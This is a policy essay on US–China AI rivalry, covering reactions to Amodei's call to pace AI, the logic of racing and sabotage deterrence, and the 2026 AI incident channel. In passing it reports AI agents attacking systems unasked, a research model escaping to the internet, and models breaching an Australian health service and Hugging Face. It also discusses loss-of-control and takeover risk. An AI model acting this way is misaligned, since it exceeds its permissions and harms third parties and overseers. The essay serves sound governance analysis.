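Unlike the Baruch Plan, the appeal to nuclear winter rested on a claim that others could check. The Soviet scientist Vladimir Aleksandrov tested it on a climate model adapted from an American one. In 1986 the American climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a better model and calculated a much milder cooling, although they still expected serious harm to harvests. Researchers still disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to matter. Gorbachev said in 2000 that the work of American and Soviet scientists on nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to him. He was recalling a policy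 he was proud of, but he had less need of an excuse than most Soviet leaders.

### Two governments reject the same appeal

The people who warn about AI are often the people who build it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, called on the industry to slow the rate at which it makes AI more capable. His reasons were that AI was increasingly building its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. He proposed first placing outside evaluators inside each company, then setting common limits among companies in democracies, and finally trying to coordinate with China and other authoritarian states.

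The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX soon backed the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

Beijing's reaction was hostile. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese state-backed newspaper called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said Amodei's real aim was "to attempt to curb China’s AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the governance of AI.

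President Trump also rejected the appeal, which he thought would help China. He called the danger of an AI takeover a hoax and said China was "the only one that is happy" about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its edge over China.

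Trump focused on the essay's proposed slowdown, which would hold back the leader, while Beijing focused on the measures that came with it. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) points out that Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them. He promised that pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". China would therefore have to accept a slower pace and remain behind, much as the Baruch Plan required the Soviet Union to stop first.

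Amodei does not hide this aim. He wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" (quoted in Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). His company had already made the same case in Senate testimony in December 2025, when Chhabra (2025) named access to advanced chips as the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's paper on AI leadership in 2028 urged democracies "not to make it easier for the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] to catch up". A Chinese official who reads all this has good grounds for thinking that the safety plan is also a plan to contain China, even though a person can consistently fear both losing control of AI and a Chinese victory.

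The charge also came from outside Beijing. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* had described an earlier essay by Amodei in similar terms that June.

### Suspicions that nothing could disprove

Chinese suspicion of safety talks is older than the essay. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, had already warned that such talks could become another attempt to contain China.

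Some Chinese commentators go further, reasoning much as Dulles did. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Chinese experts argue that both the Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse to are trying to contain China. If so, no American policy on the speed of AI could count as evidence of good faith.

China's accusations also serve its own interests. Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) discusses the motives of American companies, then praises Chinese models, which anyone can download and which compete with American ones on price. The same newspaper appeals to the shared danger when that helps its case. Its editorial against Amodei warned that shutting China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting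 global governance*, quotes a Chinese expert saying that no winner can escape the risks.

American sceptics worry that China would use a pause, or the talks themselves, to catch up. RAND's advice to avoid joint technical work reflects a similar concern about what China might learn. Former American officials who support talks have answered that Washington would learn too, and they value the talks partly for what they could reveal about Chinese advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument may reassure Congress, but it gives Beijing a reason to send people who will say very little.

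### Do the warnings protect the companies?

At home, critics accused the companies of trying to protect themselves from competitors. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, told them to slow down without asking for anything in return, writing that if they wanted to avoid building superintelligence, they could just agree not to (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He objected to suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to an approval process that would replace ordinary liability for harmful products.

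This is a fair challenge, but antitrust law is meant to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledges that some of the coordination he wants is legally difficult and would need government support.

In Global Times, Liu Dian of Fudan University argues that big companies can absorb the cost of audits and safety tests while smaller ones struggle. That is plausible whether or not the tests are necessary. Trump made nearly the opposite complaint, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Strict rules could help the leaders or bankrupt them, depending on how much the rules cost them and whether newcomers have to meet them too.

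Critics also point out that the companies have not slowed down. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of around $2 trillion, and OpenAI had released a new model days before it endorsed the appeal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but adds, "He is not worried enough to delay going public." This conduct is weaker evidence of a ploy than it seems, because a sincere company could act the same way as one that only wanted to keep newcomers out. In an assurance game, a company that fears disaster will still race if it expects its rivals to, and will ask for a joint limit while it does so.

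### What would make an appeal credible?

A state or company can make its appeal more believable by giving something up before anyone else does. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration called this propaganda, partly because the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests. A pause of a few months would have been a small sacrifice, but Gorbachev kept extending it until February 1987 while the Americans continued to test. The United States never joined because it wanted to test new weapons whatever Gorbachev's motives were.

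Anthropic has promised to admit embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors. Karpf doubts this will restrain the company much, because evaluators on ordinary salaries would work beside people who earn far more, and many would end up applying for jobs there. He also thinks such supervision works in banks only because governments require it. The promise would be a greater sacrifice for Anthropic, and so stronger evidence of its sincerity, if the company could not remove the evaluators or stop them from publishing. Even then, it would do little to reassure Beijing unless Chinese officials had some reason to trust the evaluators.

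A lagging state finds limits more persuasive when they bind the leader most. At the Washington naval conference of 1921, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes began by offering to scrap thirty large American warships, half of them still under construction, before he listed the British and Japanese ships that should go. The pacing strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also puts the burden on the leader, which may have to wait for its rival to catch up. Amodei instead promises to preserve the American lead, and would probably answer that a pause that let China draw level would be too dangerous. That leaves little room for agreement, because Washington will worry most about the limits that most reassure Beijing.

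Leaving other demands out of the appeal would be easier. Thorbecke wants to keep safety talks separate from the rest of the economic contest between the two countries. The United States could keep its chip controls without presenting them as part of a joint safety plan.

It also helps if the rival can check the evidence for itself. In July 1986 Gorbachev let American scientists from a private environmental group set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site, so outsiders no longer had to take his word that the tests had stopped. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes using such arms control experience to design AI checks that work between rivals who don't trust each other. Evidence of the danger may be easier to share than evidence of restraint. If American researchers found that a Chinese model anyone can download resisted correction, researchers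 in Beijing could repeat the test on the same model without trusting the Americans.

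## Does fear of losing control of AI give states a reason to race?

A government that sincerely fears losing control of AI may still race if it thinks the danger will be greater when its rival develops the technology first. The same fear can also lead it to consider attacking the rival's data centres.

### The case for arriving first

One argument for racing is that the more careful side should build the technology first. Anthropic uses a version of this argument to explain why it builds AI while warning about it. If powerful AI is coming anyway, it argues, developers who care about safety should be at the front. Suppose a careful developer would lose control of its system one time in ten, and a careless one three times in ten. If one of them is certain to succeed, the careful one's success would be safer for everyone. But if hurrying raises the careful developer's own risk to three in ten,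 nobody is safer because it won.

When the rivals are states, supporters of this argument mostly discuss who would hold the power, and say less about who would make fewer mistakes. In an October 2024 essay, Amodei called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". An elected government may well be a better owner of superintelligence, but that doesn't make its engineers better at controlling it. Each side is also likely to believe it is the more careful one, which makes Tan's "saviour premium" dangerous.

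Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a country a year or two ahead can slow down at the most dangerous stage, work on controlling its systems and still finish first, while a country only a month or two ahead can't. Moving quickly may also help safety research, because researchers can learn more from more capable systems and may be able to hand some of the work to them.

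The third argument is that the rival won't stop. In May 2025 an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause and Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese-run AI. Tan's model treats it as certain that the rival won't stop, but a much weaker belief can justify racing. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which the United States expects a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. The United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control, so it builds.

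A government that thought human extinction was more than twice as bad as foreign domination might choose differently. The physicist Arthur Compton took this view when he discussed whether an atomic explosion would destroy the atmosphere. He thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

Speed might also shorten the most dangerous period. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long stretch before AGI in which states misjudge each other's abilities and intentions, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage answers that competition already makes companies cut corners, and that the consequences will get worse as AI becomes more capable. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, but a race gives both sides good reason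 to be secretive.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing must also accept that racing is extremely dangerous. People who favor a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that governments understand this. But if China understands this, it will see an American project as a threat to its survival and may attack before the project is finished.

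The United States could try to keep the project secret, but data centres of the necessary size are hard to hide. China might also refrain from attacking because it expected to win the race, but the race would then be too close for the United States to spare any time for safety. The United States would lose its lead if China could steal the work, but preventing the theft would give China more reason to attack.

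States that assume AI could give one of them a decisive advantage also have more reason to fear losing control of it. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat those of the state that owns it. The system would probably have to improve very fast to give one state such an advantage, which would leave little time to develop controls. Even if the controls worked, the few people in command of the system could use it to seize power at home.

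Adding the risk of war changes the earlier calculation. If racing carries a 15 per cent chance of a war as bad as Chinese dominance, and a 10 per cent chance of losing control if there is no war, the total chance of disaster is 23.5 per cent. That is more than the 20 per cent from holding back. (The 15 per cent is invented.)

In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative trust dilemma, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same. This low threshold fits their claim that inspections could be far from perfect.

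However, these payoffs make holding back alone only slightly worse than racing together. On Katzke and Futerman's assumptions, a state that held back alone would be at its rival's mercy. If holding back alone scores −20 instead of 0, the threshold rises to about 72 per cent. Mutual racing may deserve a lower score too, and lowering it to −10 brings the threshold down to about 56 per cent. The trap is a good reason to want an agreement, but it doesn't show that weak inspections would be enough to sustain one.

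### How much would the winner gain?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner of a race would dominate everyone else. Very advanced AI might overwhelm a country with today's systems but not one that is only slightly behind. The winner would therefore need a large lead, and large leads are hard to keep. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because a follower can train its models on the leader's outputs. AI companies also can't yet stop a determined state from stealing a model. A sudden intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a large one, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control, in which case no state would have the advantage.

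The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a large lead in AI would let a state overcome its rival's nuclear weapons. He argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that an attacker could never test its plan under real conditions, while the defender could use decoys and keep its command systems off computer networks. If Fearon is right, coming second is much less frightening than Aschenbrenner suggests. But Karl Mueller of RAND points out in the same volume that what leaders believe matters more than what is technically possible. A government that wrongly expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may still attack to prevent it.

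Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present their case by changing the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma step by step:

| Payoffs after each step | Both restrained | Racing alone | Restrained alone | Both racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing causes more catastrophes | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings extra benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

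They say that racing is no longer the dominant choice after the third step. But a state with any doubt about its rival would still race then, because racing pays the same as restraint (3) if the rival holds back and more if the rival races. Restraint becomes the better choice only at the last step, and only if the state thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to hold back. The numbers are meant mainly to rank the outcomes. Even so, doubts about the prize don't seem to be enough to make restraint the better choice without some benefit from working together.

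Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reply to the idea of using a lead for safety is more persuasive. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI. Tests that reveal a danger are also of little use if the developer has too much to lose by stopping. They also argue that the rival's decision isn't fixed, because a country that races may persuade its rival that it has to race too.

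### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, grew out of fear of a rival. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt that Germany might be working on such a weapon. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the previous winter. But in 1942, as the American project was getting under way, the German authorities decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war. They kept their own research small, while the United States continued to race them for the next two years.

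In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near building an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat soon left Los Alamos because he no longer saw a reason for the work, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb ten weeks later. By then the US government had spent close to $2 billion, was still at war with Japan and was thinking about the Soviet Union.

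The American project also helped bring about a Soviet one. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and urged Stalin to start a programme. Soviet spies later obtained important secrets from Los Alamos. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's point about provoking a rival applies here, although Stalin might have wanted a bomb anyway.

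Roosevelt may still have been right to begin, since he couldn't know what Germany would decide and a Nazi bomb would have been terrible. The case is better evidence of how hard it is to stop, because the project acquired new purposes as the original one disappeared.

In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere, which would have endangered both sides. His colleagues calculated that it almost certainly couldn't, and doing so took little time away from the race to build the bomb. No comparable calculation can yet show that a superintelligent system would stay under control.

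### A lead of six to nine months

Aschenbrenner's argument requires the leading state to be far enough ahead that it can give up some of its lead. In September, Volz and Metz (2026) reported in the New York Times article *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* that Western experts generally put the leading American models around six months ahead of China's. In November, the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, by Dan Wang, put the lead at six to nine months and estimated that the United States had about seven times as much computing power. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also puts the upper figure at nine months. Ahmed points to American export controls, China's still-developing chip industry and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

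The lead in models seems to have grown only slightly, if at all, since 2025, when Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* put it at about six months. A large advantage in computing power has therefore produced a lead of less than a year, which supports the view that followers can catch up with fewer resources. But a lead of months could matter more if AI starts to speed up its own development, because each month would then bring a larger gain in ability.

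American developers have occasionally stopped work for safety. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company now trains such models without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. In August it had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios.

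These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a short time, even with American competitors close behind. But together they lasted less than a month, and the one in September was a response to a containment failure. That is different from a government deciding to use up half its lead on safety research.

There is little sign that anyone plans to use a lead in AI for safety work. Even Amodei, who wants to slow the pace of development, has written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", which gives a country a reason to preserve its lead. Wang treats the short lead as a reason to pull further ahead. A country can always find a reason to wait for a bigger lead before using any of it for safety work.

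### Threatening to sabotage the rival

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI) argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's project before letting it build superintelligence alone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives two possible motives for such sabotage: a state might fear that its rival would gain a strategic advantage, or that it would build a misaligned system, one that doesn't do what its developers intend.

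Hendrycks and his co-authors call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. An attacker might first secretly damage a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centres. Knowing this, each state would avoid the most threatening projects, especially an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems do AI research without people. To make the standoff safer, states would explain in advance how they might escalate, build data centres away from cities and let each other see more of what happens inside them.

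The first difficulty is detection. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that a state can count its rival's chips and data centres and still miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a capable model that needed much less computing infrastructure than its American counterparts. A state could also make the opposite mistake and attack a rival that was buying chips for an ordinary cloud service.

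Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5 per cent chance that the rival is seeking dominance. Intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 90 per cent of real cases and 10 per cent of harmless ones. After an alarm, the chance that the threat is real is about 32 per cent. A government that considers being dominated ten times as bad as the consequences of a successful attack would attack if that chance were above 10 per cent, so about two-thirds of its attacks would hit harmless projects. If it feared the rival's AI more, it would attack on weaker evidence.

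States would also struggle to decide what to attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that waiting until AI research is fully automated would leave almost no time to respond. An earlier threshold would include ordinary work, because a model that is better at programming is usually also better at AI research.

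Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, according to most forecasts. They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out exactly how destructive that is. But both sides would know if a cyberattack had shut down the American power grid, whereas they might never agree on whether an AI laboratory had automated its research.

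Sabotage might not achieve much, either. MIRI expects it mostly to cause delays, because developers can resume from a saved copy of a model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. An attacker might have to threaten targets unrelated to AI to deter a state that expects to dominate the world. The victim could also threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack.

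Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* later tried to estimate how likely the threats were to slow AI, using three probabilities based on his personal judgement. He put the chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it at about 70 per cent. If so, he gave a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent, which Delaney describes as the chance of a delay of six months or more. By his definitions, however, the first two steps are enough for that delay, so its chance is 42 per cent, and 25 per cent is the chance that the United States also backs down.

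### Deterrence that feeds a spiral

The sabotage proposal fits the deterrence model if one state wants to dominate the others. But a state may be racing mainly because it fears its rival, and a threat to bomb its data centres would confirm that fear.

This can happen without either side misunderstanding anything. RAND researchers led by Iskander Rehman called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that trying to dominate the world with superintelligence is the coercive act, and that sabotage would be self-defence. Washington and Beijing could each sincerely accuse the other of seeking that dominance and call their own sabotage self-defence.

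Even protecting a data centre becomes provocative, because security that keeps out thieves also takes away the rival's means of stopping a project it considers dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to harden their AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney suggests that supporters of the scheme should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity. Under both proposals, a state would leave itself exposed to a rival it doesn't trust, which is the security dilemma again. Each state may also fear an attack on its own project and strike first, like Schelling's householder and burglar.

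Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these dangers come from the race and would exist without their proposal. They say frightened governments with poor information would consider attacking anyway, so it is better for them to discuss the limits beforehand. This is a fair defence of discussing the limits, but a weaker one of telling governments that they should expect to attack, since many may not yet think of an AI project as a reason for war.

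A state that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project also needs to promise to stop its own. Rehman and colleagues observe that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it has little reason to comply. It would have more reason if it knew that its rival would stop too. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will lead to inspections that could provide this assurance, because states won't accept a halt unless they can detect and stop violations. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that combining threats with cooperation has some potential, but worry that too much hostility could destroy the cooperation.

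Other researchers at RAND would rather make it less frightening to come second. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, arguing that the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage for the winner drives the race. A separate RAND analysis argues that a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it withstood the disruption better.

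A state can make itself more resilient without trusting its rival and mostly without threatening it. Backup systems and well-prepared hospitals would help against an attack by a foreign government or by an AI system that nobody controlled. They would help much less against an AI system powerful enough to defeat every army, the kind that the argument for racing assumes.

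## What have the United States and China done about shared AI dangers?

The United States and China have agreed that advanced AI is dangerous and have promised to warn each other when something goes seriously wrong. They have not agreed to slow down, admit inspectors or limit what either may build. Most of their actions since 2023 took place at summits, and often consist of a sentence or two that each government published in its own version.

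### From Bletchley to Lima

The United States and China first signed a joint warning about AI on 1 November 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and cited both misuse and problems of control. They promised only to study the risks and meet again. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading companies to test new models before release.

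Later that month President Biden and Xi agreed in California to hold government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the White House, the American side raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, the Chinese side objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Neither government announced a second round. (Tarun Chhabra, who later testified to the Senate for Anthropic, led the American delegation with a State Department colleague.)

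In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts, and it is still the only restriction on the use of AI that the two have put in writing together. They gave up little by agreeing, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine decide on a launch. The statement also doesn't cover warning systems, so a president could order a launch because of a false alarm from an AI system without breaking the commitment.

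The Trump administration showed less interest at first. In February 2025 it refused to sign a declaration that China signed at an AI summit in Paris. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October, they agreed to a trade truce but not to AI talks.

AI came up again in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing. A month earlier, Anthropic had released Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to Chow, the model worried senior people in both countries. Chow writes that the two leaders agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety but announced few details. Lim and Kok (2026), however, write in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the leaders discussed a dialogue but did not formalize it.

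### A dialogue and a channel

The United States and China reached the formal agreement in September, during Xi's state visit to Washington. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met He Lifeng, China's chief economic official, in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the dialogue was now in place, and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

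At their summit, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". This is the seventh of eight items in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The White House published almost the same wording late on 25 September. A few hours earlier, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, had described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

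Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. China's published summary does not mention such a comparison.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

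Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Xi calls on the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The article presents this as Xi's opinion and reports no reply from Trump. It also does not mention the dialogue, the incident channel or military AI.

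BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump described an agreement and said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with strong interest, though without defining it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation of AI the same day.

Bessent then said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither leader had announced this. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks included it.

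| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks (September) | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange (September) | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Content of the talks (November) | Testing before release, human judgement, incident alerts | No specific topics |
| Guardrails (Shenzhen) | The leaders agreed that some are needed | Xi says the two countries should coordinate on safety |
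| Military AI (Shenzhen) | Humans must always be involved | Not mentioned |

The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference probably matters little as long as Washington means AI in general. If an American official took "super intelligence" literally, the channel would cover much less than Beijing expects.

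Bessent's claim about military AI matters more, and it goes further than the Lima statement because it covers all military decisions, not just nuclear ones. But its word "involved" is weaker than Lima's "control". An officer who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds is involved but may not be in control. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Without a text, the two governments can't check whether they understood the agreement the same way.

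As of 5 December, neither government appeared to have announced a November meeting of the dialogue or an opening date for the channel. They may regard the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. The 1963 hotline opened 71 days after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the memorandum. The same amount of time had passed by 5 December since the end of Xi's visit to Washington, and a secure link is much easier to set up now than a telegraph circuit through Helsinki was then. The two leaders could announce something at the G20 summit in Florida later in December, which Xi intends to attend.

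### The channel and the 1971 agreement

In 1971, American and Soviet negotiators left each government a good deal of discretion, but they wrote down which events they wanted to be told about. The AI channel between the United States and China has no published rules so far.

| | 1971 accidents agreement | 2026 AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| Form | One signed text with nine articles | A sentence in each government's own summary |
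| What triggers a notice | A possible nuclear detonation, unidentified objects on warning systems, or interference with those systems | A "serious" incident, which nobody has defined |
| Who judges whether to report | The government with the information | Not stated |
| Who sends the notice | The government, by hotline if urgent | Either government, through an office not yet named |
| Advance notice | Missile launches towards the other country | None |
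| Limiting the harm | Each side tries to make its own weapon harmless | No commitment |
| Asking for an explanation | Allowed | Not stated |
| Private firms | Not covered, and hardly relevant | Not mentioned, although firms run most of the models |

Two incidents in 2026 show how hard it would be to define what should trigger a notice. In June, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, an OpenAI model in a training and evaluation exercise entered non-public parts of an Australian service for health insurance statistics, though OpenAI found no evidence that it reached any patient's records. In July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Neither case threatened China, so a narrow rule would not have required a notice. But a Chinese official might reasonably want to know that American models were getting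 out of their test environments, because the next one could end up in a Chinese network.

That is also when a warning would be most useful. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, Reuters, 2026) describes an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network or starts a military cyber operation. The victim might have minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked it. In 1971 the comparable danger was a stray missile, which radar could at least trace to a country. Investigators may need weeks to trace a cyberattack, and may still not know whether anyone ordered it.

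### Who would tell the government?

In 1971 each superpower's armed forces owned the weapons and operated the radars, so the government that had promised to report an accident would normally know about it first. American AI companies own their models and will usually learn of an accident before Washington does. The published parts of the September agreement do not require any company to report one. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but a warning that took two weeks to reach Washington would not help in a crisis that lasted minutes. Chinese companies have less freedom to keep an incident from their government, but a local official or manager who fears blame may still delay reporting it, as in Wuhan.

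Reporting an AI incident would also reveal more than reporting a radar sighting did in 1971. A government that reports an escaped model may reveal that the model exists, what it can do and which weakness let it escape. The company that developed it could face lawsuits, and the rival could use the report as proof of carelessness. Moscow and Beijing both hid disease outbreaks that might have been their fault, and AI incidents are nearly always somebody's fault.

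The receiving government has to judge whether a notice is true, a problem that hardly arose with stray missiles. A state whose hackers have been caught could falsely claim that one of its AI systems had escaped, so a notice sent after the intrusion is discovered is weak evidence. A notice that arrives before then is much more convincing, because a government running a deliberate operation would ruin it by sending one. Technical records could support a later claim, but the company and its government would be especially reluctant to hand them over.

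### What experts say is missing

Chinese and American experts mostly ask for the same things. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants the two governments to name the departments responsible, specify which incidents require notice, and bring officials and technical experts together regularly. His colleague Zhou Bo wants clear conditions for making contact. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche similarly argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the countries lack shared criteria for notifying each other and a common idea of how to respond. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

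The experts Reuters interviewed propose more than communication. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* says they want to put nuclear systems off limits, require human control over cyberattacks with serious consequences, and set up a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI. Only the hotline resembles anything the governments have agreed to in writing. Sun still thinks the channel is worth having, because the two sides only need to recognise that both are vulnerable, without having to trust each other first.

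Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, agrees that a notification system would be easy to achieve, but doubts that the two governments would use it well. Past incidents support his doubt. In 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Beijing has tended to withhold contact when it is angry, which is when an incident channel matters most. At the September summit the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". They listed it separately from the AI channel, although a serious AI incident could easily become a military crisis.

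Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, considers the nuclear risk reduction centres of 1987 as a model, provided that the governments avoid the centres' limitations. The centres' staff handle routine notices all year, so they know the equipment and each other before anything goes wrong. An AI channel reserved for emergencies might go unused for years. The two governments could use it regularly to announce large tests or new models, but neither has publicly proposed this.

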